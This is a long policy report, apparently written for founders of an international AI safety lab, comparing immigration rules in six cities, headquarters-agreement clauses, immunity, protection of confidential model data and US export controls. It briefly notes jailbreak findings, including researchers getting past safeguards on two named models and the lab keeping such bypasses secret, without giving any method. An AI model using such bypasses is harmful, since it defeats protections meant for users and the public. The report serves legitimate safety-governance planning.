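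Salmon notes that many postdocs and technicians earn less than £50,271. At the lab, the researcher's €150,000 salary is about £131,000, enough for the three-year path even without a Global Talent visa. A junior employee on €60,000 would earn about £52,000, barely enough for the five-year path. The lab could spare all its staff a ten-year wait by setting its lowest London salary slightly above the five-year threshold and raising it whenever the threshold rises.

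### The United States

The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability. Applicants need a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, which include influential research, judging other people's work and high pay. The professor would qualify. The researcher might, with a good lawyer, but the engineer probably would not. An O-1 holder's partner can't work on a dependent visa.

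The EB-1 is a green card, so it gives permanent residence straight away and lets the researcher's partner work. People with extraordinary ability can apply for themselves. Employers can apply for outstanding researchers, but a private employer must show at least three full-time researchers and a record of research accomplishments, which a new lab won't have. Applicants born in India or China also wait several years, because US law limits the share of green cards that go to people born in any one country. Some others may not be able to apply from abroad, since the State Department has announced a pause in immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries, according to Texas State University.

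The H-1B is a temporary visa for jobs that need at least a bachelor's degree. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, and companies compete for them in a lottery. A rule issued in December 2025 made the lottery favour higher-paid jobs. A job at the top of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the bottom gets one, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026).

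Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap. A lab that qualified could hire the engineer at any time of year without a lottery, which would be its biggest immigration advantage in the Bay Area. According to the law firm Duane Morris, someone on another employer's payroll can also qualify by spending at least half their working time on duties at an exempt organisation, including remote work within the United States. An AI company could therefore use the exemption to second a foreign engineer to the lab.

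The cap exemption also makes it harder for companies to hire away the lab's researchers. A researcher hired outside the cap would normally have to enter the lottery to join a company, while a Global Talent holder in London could start at Google DeepMind the following week. This restriction will also lead some good recruits to take a company's offer instead of the lab's.

A proposed rule that would change who qualifies for the exemptions has been under White House review since 24 August 2026, and its text is still secret (Espinoza Jaen, 2026). SHRM, a human resources association, warns that the rule could affect non-profit research organisations. If the lab lost its exemption, an engineer who accepted a job in April, just after the annual lottery, would have to wait for the next lottery and might not win a place. If the engineer did win, the visa would not start until that October, 18 months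 after they accepted the job.

### The $100,000 fee

President Trump signed a proclamation on 19 September 2025 that imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people outside the United States. The fee did not apply to foreign students already in the country or to renewals of existing visas. AIP notes that there was no general exemption for universities and other employers outside the annual H-1B cap, so the fee would have applied to most of the lab's recruits from abroad.

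Courts then disagreed about whether the fee was legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down nationwide in a case brought by 20 states. According to the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026), the judge found that the fee was a tax, and that the president's power to restrict entry doesn't include a power to tax. The judge also found that the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure.

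The government kept collecting the fee for a few more weeks while it asked the appeals court in Boston to suspend the ruling. The court refused on 24 July because the government had not shown that it was likely to win. Employers could then file as they had before the proclamation, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's notice to staff, *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026).

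In September Trump renewed the proclamation for another year. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported that appeals in both cases were still pending. Neither appeals court appears to have ruled since. The fee remains in the proclamation, but the government can't collect it. The Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

On 24 August 2026 the government proposed a second, separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, through the ordinary rulemaking process. According to *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), an announcement by the immigration agency USCIS, non-profit research organisations outside the cap would not pay. The second fee would therefore affect the lab only if it lost its exemption.

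If the courts revived the first fee and the lab brought all 100 foreign recruits to the Bay Area on H-1Bs, it would pay $10 million, or about €8.7 million. This large one-time payment would be less than a tenth of the lab's annual staff budget. The fee would strain a small university department's budget far more.

The fee probably did more damage by deterring employers from recruiting abroad. Forum Together cites government statistics showing that American consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier. Employers still filled the cap for the next fiscal year, presumably in part by hiring foreigners already in the United States who were exempt from the fee. The lab could do the same at a Bay Area branch, since most of the specialists it wants there already live nearby. A main campus that had to bring 100 people from other countries would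 be much more exposed to the fee.

### Zurich, Paris, Montreal and Singapore

Switzerland limits work permits for people from outside the EU and its free-trade partners. The quota for 2026 was 8,500 (4,500 residence permits and 4,000 short-term ones), with a separate allowance for British citizens. Even if all 100 foreign recruits needed residence permits, they would take about 2% of those permits. Zurich receives part of the quota but can ask for more from a federal reserve.

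The priority test is a bigger obstacle than the quota. The lab has to show that it could not find a suitable person in Switzerland or the EU, and that it is paying the usual local salary. It could easily make that case for the professor, and probably for the researcher. The engineer is much harder to justify, because Europe has many good engineers with a bachelor's degree and a few years of experience. Graduates of Swiss universities can be exempt from the test if their work has high scientific or economic value, so a lab in Zurich could more easily hire foreigners who had just graduated from ETH.

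A Swiss residence permit normally lets the researcher's partner work. But Indian citizens usually wait ten years for permanent settlement, or five if they integrate well and learn the local language. Americans and Canadians generally wait five years.

France's Talent residence permit has a version for researchers, which requires at least a master's degree and a hosting agreement with an approved research institution. The professor and the researcher would both qualify if the lab gets approved first or hires through a partner such as Inria. The engineer has no master's degree, so the lab would have to use the EU Blue Card version, for which a three-year degree is enough. That version requires a salary of roughly €60,000, which the engineer's offer easily exceeds.

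Partners in these categories get a permit that lets them work for any employer without applying separately for permission. Of the six systems, only Britain's is as simple for the researcher's household. The weak point is that local offices in and around Paris can be slow to issue and renew permits. Settlement after five years requires French, which many people in an English-speaking lab won't learn unless the lab gives them time for lessons.

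Under Canada's Global Talent Stream, the federal government aims to approve the employer's request in two weeks and the work permit in another two, although it doesn't always manage this. The stream's list of eligible occupations includes software engineers and several related jobs, so an engineer doesn't need a doctorate. Partners of highly skilled workers can usually get an open work permit, which lets them take almost any job.

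In 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people on American H-1B visas and filled the places within two days. It announced a new accelerated pathway for H-1B holders in its 2025 budget, according to Forum Together. The government later launched a C$1.7 billion programme to bring in more than 1,000 researchers. Much of that money is for university chairs, so the lab could use it for the professor only through a joint appointment with a university.

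However, Montreal is in Quebec, which approves many foreign workers itself and selects its own permanent economic immigrants. Someone who would qualify to settle permanently in Toronto with only English may need good French to do so in Montreal. This affects all three recruits but doesn't stop any of them from arriving.

Singapore has the quickest route. Its Employment Pass requires a minimum salary that rises with age, and most applicants must also score 40 points. They can earn up to 20 points each for salary and qualifications, up to 20 if few of the employer's professionals share their nationality, and up to 20 if many of the employer's professionals are local. They can earn more if they work in a shortage occupation or their employer takes part in national economic plans.

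The engineer would earn about S$11,300 a month, which is probably enough for 20 points. An ordinary recognised degree adds 10. If Indian citizens hold between 5% and 25% of the lab's professional jobs, the engineer gets another 10, for a total of 40, which is exactly the pass mark. If their share reached 25%, the engineer would lose those 10 points and the lab would need to find them elsewhere. The system would discourage the lab from hiring too many people of one nationality, which may suit an international body.

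Singapore's Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass lasts five years, isn't tied to one employer and lets the holder's partner work. It is for people who earn at least S$30,000 a month or have outstanding achievements. The professor could qualify by reputation. The researcher earns about S$18,800 a month, so they would need an Employment Pass instead, and their partner would need an employer willing to obtain a separate work pass.

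### Where each recruit gets stuck

| City | Professor | Engineer | Researcher with a working partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | No serious obstacle | No serious obstacle | Delay in settlement if the partner arrives later |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Years in the green card queue | Lottery, if the lab loses its exemption | Partner can't work at first |
| Zurich | Usually ten years to settlement | Priority test | Usually ten years to settlement |
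| Paris | Lab must be an approved host | Researcher permit closed, but Blue Card open | Lab must be an approved host |
| Montreal | French needed to settle | French needed to settle | French needed to settle |
| Singapore | No guaranteed settlement | Few points to spare | Partner needs their own work pass |

London is the easiest of the six for this group. It admits all three, lets the partner work, and offers a fairly short path to settlement at the salaries the lab would pay. Paris is almost as easy once the lab has its approval. Montreal admits people just as readily but is less likely to let them stay if they don't speak French.

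Whether a researcher's partner can work is the most underrated part of this comparison. In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, friends and family mattered to more people than easy immigration did, and a visa that ends a partner's career affects the family too. If half of the 100 foreign recruits had working partners, a lab in the Bay Area or Singapore could interrupt 50 partners' careers.

In the United States, a partner on the H-1B family visa can usually apply to work only once the government has approved the first stage of the main holder's green card. Approval could take less than a year if the lab starts the process immediately. The lab could also help partners in Singapore find employers, but some researchers will turn down the job before the lab has a chance to help.

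### When the rules change after arrival

A fast, cheap visa can still be a poor choice for researchers who want to settle long term. Singapore decides on applications in two weeks, but it has no fixed timetable for permanent residence and doesn't publish the standard for granting it. Switzerland takes longer and renews its permits every year at first, but researchers there have a much clearer idea of what to expect after ten years.

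A visa costs much less than losing an employee. At €500,000 per employee per year, a post left empty for six months means about €250,000 of lost research, enough to cover British visa costs for ten families. Founders should therefore accept high fees, within reason, in return for stable rules.

By that standard the United States is the riskiest host. People on H-1B and O-1 visas who lose their jobs generally have up to 60 days to find another employer or leave. In September 2026 the government proposed abolishing this grace period. In *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*, de Guzman (2026) reports that some workers would become removable immediately. Shen (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, that a single job loss could separate a family.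 The British government, by contrast, says in its Budget that it will work towards giving the most highly skilled sponsored workers a grace period of up to six months.

Forum Together lists a further American proposal that could take away the right to work from partners who already have it, although the government has not published a draft. Law360's *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee* describes another, which would charge foreign graduates $70,000 for permission to work in their field after their studies, plus $30,000 for those in science and technology. Many young researchers at a Bay Area lab would come from Stanford or Berkeley through that scheme. Some of these proposals will probably fail or change, but staff would have to decide about houses and schools before they knew which.

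Britain's new settlement rules will apply to people who already live there, so someone who came in 2023 on £45,000 and expected to settle in 2028 could now wait until 2033. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes* argues that the changes would make it harder for workers to change jobs and to integrate. It also reports that work visas, including those for dependants, fell by 62% between their 2023 peak and the year to June 2026. Most of the tightening was aimed at lower-paid workers, and it has not affected the Global Talent visa so far. The Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026) reports 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, with no increase despite the government's attention. The current rules pose little risk to highly paid researchers, but those researchers have now seen a British government change the terms for people who had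 already moved.

The other hosts have similar problems. In November 2025, Quebec closed a popular route to permanent residence, which dismayed people who had moved there expecting to use it, and politicians then argued about whether to reopen it. Swiss voters approved limits on EU immigration in 2014, and the EU then restricted Swiss access to its research funding for several years. France elects a new president in 2027, and immigration will be one of the main issues. Singapore regularly raises its salary requirements, but it tends to announce increases well in advance, and they would barely affect a lab that pays well.

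Founders can reduce the risk to staff without knowing which rules will change. The lab should choose the longest permit available, pay for immigration lawyers, and start each permanent residence application as soon as the person qualifies. In Paris and Montreal it should offer French lessons during working hours from the first week, since a researcher who waits until year four may not pass the language test in time. If the lab has a second site, it can also promise a job there to anyone who loses the right to stay. For example, an engineer forced to leave the Bay Area could move to the London site and keep working with the same team, as long as the lab has checked beforehand that the engineer qualifies for a British visa.

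## Negotiating a headquarters agreement with the host state

A treaty organisation can avoid most of these visa problems because its staff live in the host country under a headquarters agreement. This treaty between the organisation and its host state sets the organisation's legal status, its protection from local courts and officials, and the privileges of its staff. A private foundation usually gets no such agreement, although some hosts make exceptions for bodies that governments control.

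CERN is the closest precedent, because many governments fund it and two of them host it. Its original agreement with Switzerland, *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche Nucléaire* (1955), is only eight pages long. CERN now lists nine agreements with or between its two hosts, on matters such as leases, radiation and emergencies. The lab's founders could also start with a short agreement and add others later.

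### What each clause does

The lab needs legal personality to sign contracts, own equipment and go to court in its own name. Host states grant it routinely, so there is little to negotiate.

If an organization's premises are inviolable, the host state's officials may not enter without its consent. Swiss officials, for example, need the express consent of CERN's director-general. France's agreement with the European Space Agency (ESA), printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2025), presumes consent in a fire or similar emergency, which seems sensible. An AI safety lab would want inviolability mainly to protect its servers.

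CERN has immunity from suit, so nobody can take it to a Swiss court unless its council agrees. The authorities also can't search or confiscate its property. Most staff have only functional immunity, which covers what they do, say and write as part of their official work, but not private matters such as unpaid rent.

The lab has an unusual reason to want immunity. It may publish evidence that a company's new model is dangerous, and the company could sue for defamation or breach of confidence. Even a weak case could occupy the lab's managers for years.

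Tax exemption covers both the organisation and its staff. For the lab, the biggest saving is probably the sales tax on computers. At the standard 20% rate in France and Britain, €100 million of chips would incur €20 million in tax, which a public research body often can't reclaim.

The London researcher on €150,000 pays about €57,000 in income tax and national insurance, so exempting 100 foreign recruits from both would cost the British government €5.7 million a year. CERN's 1955 agreement exempts only staff who aren't Swiss. A similar clause in London would leave British staff with much lower take-home pay than foreign colleagues on the same salary. Some organisations avoid this by exempting everyone from national tax and charging an internal tax instead. American staff might still owe US tax on part of their salary wherever they worked.

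France and the European Space Agency (ESA) spent years on a small tax question. ESA salaries were already exempt, but the French tax office counted them when it set the rate on a household's other income, such as a partner's salary. France eventually gave up this practice. Le Gleut (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, calls the concession a real competitive advantage because no other member state has made it in its agreement with ESA. ESA had only 375 accredited staff in France in 2025, so few households will benefit.

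Entry and residence matter much more to the lab. Switzerland agreed not to apply immigration restrictions to CERN's staff, or to anyone else CERN invites, whatever their nationality. A similar clause for a lab in Zurich would remove the quota and the priority test, so the 26-year-old engineer would be as easy to hire as the professor. But Switzerland kept the right to take any precautions needed for its security. France did the same in its own agreement with CERN, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972).

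Work rights for families have improved since 1955. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), a staff member's partner can show employers an official document confirming that the quota and the priority test don't apply. A partner who finds a job gets a special permit and pays ordinary Swiss tax. France also lets the families of ESA staff work if they meet the usual requirements of their profession.

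Staff members' special residence rights normally end with the job. A researcher who left a Zurich lab for Google would need an ordinary permit, and the Swiss foreign ministry decides case by case whether to allow departing staff extra time. Founders should ask the host to count years at the lab towards permanent residence, because it might not do so otherwise.

Exemption from social security would spare the lab employers' contributions, which are high in France, but Switzerland requires an exempt organisation to run its own scheme. A lab with 200 technical staff is too small to run a pension fund efficiently, so it would do better to join another organisation's scheme or stay in the national one.

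The last group of clauses covers disputes with the host and how the agreement ends. If CERN and Switzerland disagree about what their agreement means, either can take the dispute to a three-member tribunal. If they can't agree on a revision, either can end the agreement with two years' notice. ESA has better protection in France, where its agreement lasts as long as it has a site there, unless ESA dissolves or France leaves the ESA convention. A lab that intends to stay for decades should ask for terms like ESA's.

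If negotiations get stuck, founders should hold out for entry rights, partners' right to work, protected archives, immunity for the lab's findings and relief from sales tax. Many other privileges achieve little, and asking for them uses up goodwill. The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *Ordonnance no 2022-533* (2022) allows international organisations to buy untaxed wine and spirits, within an annual quota. ESA can buy 200 litres of untaxed fuel a month for each official vehicle. Such perks don't improve research, and they look bad in the press.

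### How long it takes

An organisation has to exist before it can sign anything. The founders therefore sign a treaty, or adopt some other founding document, and enough of them ratify it. The host then recognises the organisation under its own law, the two sides negotiate, and the host's parliament or government approves the result. The time this takes varies enormously:

| Agreement | Founding treaty signed | Agreement signed | Parliament approved | Months from signing to approval |
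|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Switzerland | July 1953 | June 1955 | September 1955 | 4 |
| CERN and France | July 1953 | September 1965 | November 1966 | 14 |
| ITER and France | November 2006 | November 2007 | February 2008 | 3 |
| ESA and France | May 1975 | March 2023 | April 2026 | 37 |

ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, completed the process the quickest, taking 15 months from its founding treaty, compared with 27 for CERN in Switzerland. The headquarters agreement came less than a year after the treaty, according to the preamble to the Sénat's *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l'Organisation internationale ITER* (2007). The French government (2008) published the agreement after Parliament approved it.

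ESA sent France a first draft in July 2017. The tax question held up the talks until early 2023, and after signing, the government took more than two and a half years to send the bill to Parliament. ESA could wait because its 1975 convention already gave it most of what it needed. A World Bank office in Paris also had to wait. France signed that agreement in May 2022, and the bill did not reach the Assemblée nationale until July 2023.

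The lab could start work before its headquarters agreement is in force. CERN began building on its Swiss site in 1954, a year before it had an agreement. France can now grant an organization temporary privileges by decree for two years, plus a third year if it and the organization have signed an agreement that isn't yet in force. That would have been more than enough time for ITER, but not for ESA. Founders could also agree on a text with the host before they sign the founding treaty, so that the host's parliament can consider both together.

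A headquarters agreement binds only one host, which is a problem for a lab with sites in several countries. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026) explains that immunity can also come from an organisation's statutes or from a protocol among its members. According to CERN Courier, CERN used a protocol to extend its legal status to member states other than its hosts, which makes it easier to move staff between countries. The lab's founders could put the main protections in the founding treaty.

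### Which hosts can cover a body without a treaty

| Host | Law | Who approves | Can it cover a body that no treaty created? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Host State Act, 2007 | Federal Council | Yes, in several categories |
| United Kingdom | International Organisations Act, 1968 | Both Houses of Parliament | Not in practice |
| United States | International Organizations Immunities Act, 1945 | President | Only with Congress's authority |
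| Canada | Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act, 1991 | Cabinet | Yes, if at least two states are members |
| Singapore | International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act, 1948 | President, on the cabinet's advice | Probably, if governments are members |
| France | Individual treaties, plus the 2022 ordinance | Parliament for treaties, government for decrees | Yes, if at least three states including France are members |

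Switzerland has the most flexible law. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), usually called the Host State Act, lets the government (the Federal Council) conclude headquarters agreements itself. An "international institution" can get the same protection as a treaty organisation if it has a similar structure, does work that governments normally do, and has international recognition. A policy document adopted by a group of states can count as recognition. A Swiss foundation that has the funding governments on its board and is backed by a joint declaration might therefore get full immunity without a treaty. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a Swiss foundation with a headquarters agreement.

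A weaker category covers "quasi-governmental" organisations, whose members are mostly states or public bodies. They can get protected archives, tax relief, and entry rights for foreign staff, but the organisation itself gets no immunity from suit. Ordinary non-governmental organisations don't qualify for any of these privileges.

France doesn't rely only on individual treaties, despite its reputation. Under a 2022 ordinance, a non-profit association or foundation can qualify for special status if its members include three states, one of them France, and its work resembles that of an international organisation. The status is permanent, according to *Instruction ministérielle* (2023), the French foreign ministry's guidance to officials. Staff are exempt from income tax and can enter France more easily, and their partners can work there. The organisation is immune from civil suits, but its archives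 and premises are not inviolable, so the Swiss options are better for a lab that holds companies' secrets.

The *International Organisations Act 1968* covers organisations to which Britain and other states belong. The British government can't grant them more privileges and immunities than an international agreement requires. The lab's founders would therefore have to get everything they want into the treaty, because civil servants couldn't add it later. The procedure is routine. The UK Parliament's *International Organisations Act 1968* page lists 16 instruments since 2017, including one in 2024 for the body that Britain, Italy and Japan set up to develop a fighter aircraft. Because the Act depends on membership, Parliament had to pass the *International Sugar Organisation Act 1973* to preserve that organisation's status when Britain left it.

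The American law covers organisations in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an act of Congress. Congress has extended the law to a few others, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Global Fund, a Swiss foundation that pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The president grants coverage by executive order and can limit or revoke it the same way, which makes it a weak basis for a permanent campus. Canada's law includes intergovernmental organisations "whether or not established by treaty", though a lab in Montreal would also need Quebec's cooperation on provincial taxes. Singapore hosts the secretariat of APEC, an economic forum that was not created by treaty, so it can probably accommodate an informal arrangement between governments.

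### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The International Finance Corporation, the Washington-based arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen, including Budha Ismail Jam, said the plant had ruined their water and fishing grounds. They sued the corporation in the United States because it hadn't enforced the loan's environmental conditions.

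The 1945 act gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments, which at the time was almost complete. In 1976, Congress passed a law that lets people sue foreign governments over their commercial activities, among other things. In February 2019, the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that international organisations have whatever immunity foreign governments have today, rather than the immunity those governments had in 1945.

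Lower courts still dismissed the case brought by Jam and his neighbours, because the conduct they complained about had mostly taken place in India, outside the exception for commercial activity in the United States. The ruling has therefore had less effect than many organisations feared, but it makes a Bay Area lab easier to sue than a lab in Geneva with CERN's terms. A landlord or cloud company could probably sue the lab over an unpaid bill. A company that disliked a published evaluation would have a harder time, since the 1976 law keeps governments immune from most libel claims. If the lab charged for its tests, though, a lawyer might argue that the whole activity was commercial.

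The Supreme Court pointed out that an organisation's founding treaty can set a different level of immunity from the one in the 1945 act. Founders who want more immunity would have to write it into the treaty and get the United States to ratify the treaty.

### People who can't sue

Immunity can leave people with real grievances and no court to hear them. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation in London, ran out of money in 1985 while trying to support the price of tin, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989, the House of Lords ruled that the creditors couldn't make the member states pay. The states eventually settled for £182.5 million, a small part of the debt.

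Staff can have just as little legal protection. In 2005, a fisheries organisation in Nova Scotia that had no internal tribunal dismissed a senior manager, Tissa Amaratunga. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2013 that he couldn't sue for wrongful dismissal but could claim the severance pay due under the organisation's rules.

The usual answer to concerns about immunity is that the organisation can waive it. CERN's director-general must waive a staff member's immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm CERN, but the director-general also decides what would harm CERN. Although waiver works well enough when an employee has embarrassed the organisation, it works badly when the complaint is about the organisation itself.

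Independent tribunals are a better way to settle staff disputes. CERN accepts the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva, which hears employment disputes for dozens of international bodies. The tribunal works mostly from written documents and can take years, but CERN doesn't control it. For suppliers and landlords, the equivalent is an arbitration clause in every contract.

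European law puts some pressure on organisations to provide these alternatives. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two contractors at ESA's centre in Darmstadt who wanted German courts to treat them as ESA employees. The court accepted ESA's immunity, partly because the men had other reasonable ways to pursue their claims. The Host State Act requires the government to make sure every headquarters agreement provides for settling private disputes. France's 2022 ordinance is tougher, since it grants an organisation immunity in an employment or contract dispute only if the other side has access to a fair and impartial procedure.

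None of this gives much protection to members of the public who have no contract with the lab. If a dangerous file leaked from its servers and somebody used it to hurt people, the victims couldn't take the lab to arbitration. The lab could buy liability insurance and agree in advance to waive immunity for personal injury claims. The waiver would reduce its independence only slightly, because a company that dislikes an evaluation can't plausibly claim that it caused personal injury.

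### Confidential model data

A lab that tests unreleased models will hold material that companies guard closely, such as model weights, training data and records of how a model failed. If the lab's archives are inviolable, the host's police and courts can't seize this material or force the lab to produce it. CERN's agreement protects every document CERN owns or holds. ESA's newer agreement with France explicitly covers computer data and storage devices, wherever they are and whoever holds them. The lab should copy ESA's wording, since some of its data may be on a contractor's machines.

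A headquarters agreement with France would bind only French authorities. If a lab in Paris rented servers in Virginia, an American court could order the cloud company to hand over the lab's data, unless the United States had also agreed to protect it. The safest course is to keep the most sensitive files on the lab's own machines in the host state. Immunity also doesn't remove export controls, which may restrict what a company can send to the lab.

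Sharing a document can end its protection. In another case about the Tin Council, the House of Lords held that papers lost their inviolability once the council deliberately gave them to outsiders. A lab that sends an evaluation to a ministry or a company may be unable to stop a court from obtaining that copy.

Suppose a model harms people after the lab has found the fault and warned the company privately. The victims' lawyers couldn't force the lab to produce its results, but they could demand the company's copy, and that may be a good thing. The lab should therefore report every serious finding to the company in writing, so that the lab's archives never hold the only evidence of what the company knew.

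Chatham House notes that some evaluations may require a copy of the model, which could put the developer's commercial interests at risk. Inviolability keeps the police out of the lab but doesn't protect it from hackers, and the lab's immunity would prevent a developer from suing if its model's weights leaked. Developers would therefore probably insist on arbitration, with damages that might exceed the lab's annual budget. Unless the funding states guaranteed these payments, the lab might have to examine the most valuable models on the developers' own premises.

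The lab could reassure companies by letting the host's cyber-security agency inspect its defences, under rules that keep the inspectors away from the models themselves. CERN has a similar arrangement for radiation safety. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), an announcement by the French nuclear regulator ASN, describes an agreement that lets the host countries' authorities monitor safety at CERN while respecting its international status.

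## Checking export controls on technology shared with staff

Export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, sometimes apply when one colleague shares information with another in the same room. Immunity can keep the host's police away from the lab's servers, but it doesn't determine which of the lab's researchers may read the data on them. American export controls matter in all six cities because most of the models and chips the lab would work with come from American companies.

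### Why a conversation can count as an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The law treats this as an export because the person can take the knowledge home without sending any documents. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* adds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

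A release can be informal. The definition in *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) includes spoken and written exchanges, and any inspection that reveals the technology. If a biologist in Berkeley explains an unpublished method for producing a dangerous pathogen while a Chinese colleague is listening, the biologist has exported the method to China.

The rules on file permissions are less clear. Using a password or key to release technology to someone requires the same authorisation as giving it to them directly, so an administrator who gives a colleague access to a restricted folder may need a licence. But it counts as a release only if the colleague actually learns something from the files. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, explained that potential access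 is not a release. Sharing a folder that nobody opens is probably not an export, but the lab would need good logs to prove that nobody opened it.

Sharing controlled American technology with an employee from another country can also require a licence outside the United States, where this is called a deemed reexport. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in one country that receives such technology and employs someone from another. Before showing that person the technology, the firm has to get any licence it would need to send the technology to their country.

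### The American test, step by step

The lab first has to check whether an item is subject to US rules. Those rules cover anything in the United States, American goods and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American parts or tools. They exclude published information, including papers, patents, open conference talks and model weights that anyone can download. Confidential documentation from an American company remains subject to the rules even if it is moved to Zurich.

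The next step is to check whether the technology is controlled. "Technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled items, and a lab can share technology that isn't on it with most people in most countries without a licence. The list has no entry for ordinary language models, so an account of how a company trained its chatbot is usually not controlled.

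AI safety research is more likely than most AI research to involve technology on the control list, because it tests models for dangerous abilities. The list covers know-how for producing certain pathogens and for developing some hacking tools, and test records could contain either. The Harvard essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to make a controlled item. If he is right, a transcript with a model's instructions for making a weapon could need a licence even when the model itself does not.

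The lab then has to check who would receive the technology. The deemed-export rule treats everyone as a foreign person except American citizens, green card holders and certain refugees. The government also keeps a list of organisations, including several Chinese universities, to which almost any transfer needs a licence. A visitor who still works for one of those universities is therefore a harder case than a Chinese citizen who works only for the lab.

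For people with ties to more than one country, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence normally counts. A researcher from Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and one who keeps a Chinese passport but later gets permanent residence in Britain should count as British. How quickly a country grants permanent residence therefore matters. A well-paid Chinese researcher could stop counting as Chinese after about three years in London, but would usually have to wait ten in Zurich. A green card would have the same effect in the Bay Area, but people born in China wait years for one. The separate American rules on arms are stricter because they count every citizenship a person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

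If no exclusion applies, the last step is to check whether the item needs a licence for the country concerned. Many items need a licence for China but not for Britain or Canada. Even an unlisted item needs one if the sender knows it is meant for certain weapons or military-intelligence uses, or if BIS has written to the sender to require one.

### Where confidential access breaks the research exclusion

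Universities mostly avoid these controls through the fundamental research exclusion. The US rules do not apply to technology that arises from research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted commercial or security restrictions on publishing it. This exclusion should cover much of what the lab produces, such as a new benchmark or a better way to examine a model's internal workings.

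The exclusion covers a project's results, but not controlled technology supplied for the research. A company's confidential documentation therefore stays under US rules even if the lab publishes its paper openly.

If the access contract lets the company veto publication, the lab's own results lose the exclusion as well. Companies may review a manuscript to protect patents or remove confidential information they supplied, as long as the researchers remain free to publish everything else. The lab could reasonably give them 30 days to request specific deletions, but it should refuse any contract that lets them block a paper.

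Sometimes the lab will want to keep a finding secret, such as a reliable way around the safeguards on a model that millions of people use. The exclusion also doesn't cover results that nobody intends to publish. Most such findings will not be on the control list, so staff can share them anyway, but somebody needs to check the ones about biology and hacking.

### Model weights and the June 2026 order

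In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a category to the control list for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

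No general control on weights has replaced it. Going by the list alone, an American company could probably send a model's weights to the lab in any of the six cities without a licence. But the government has shown that it can impose a control on a particular model within hours.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It followed reports that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not check users' nationalities in real time, it switched off both models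 for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the whole requirement on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

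The order may not have been legal. Someone who uses a hosted model sends it text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the code. In three opinions, the last in 2014, BIS had accepted that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The regulation also excludes compiled programs from deemed exports, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. The Harvard essay argues that this exclusion weakens the government's most likely defence, that foreign laboratories can copy a model by asking it enough questions. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether it was legal.

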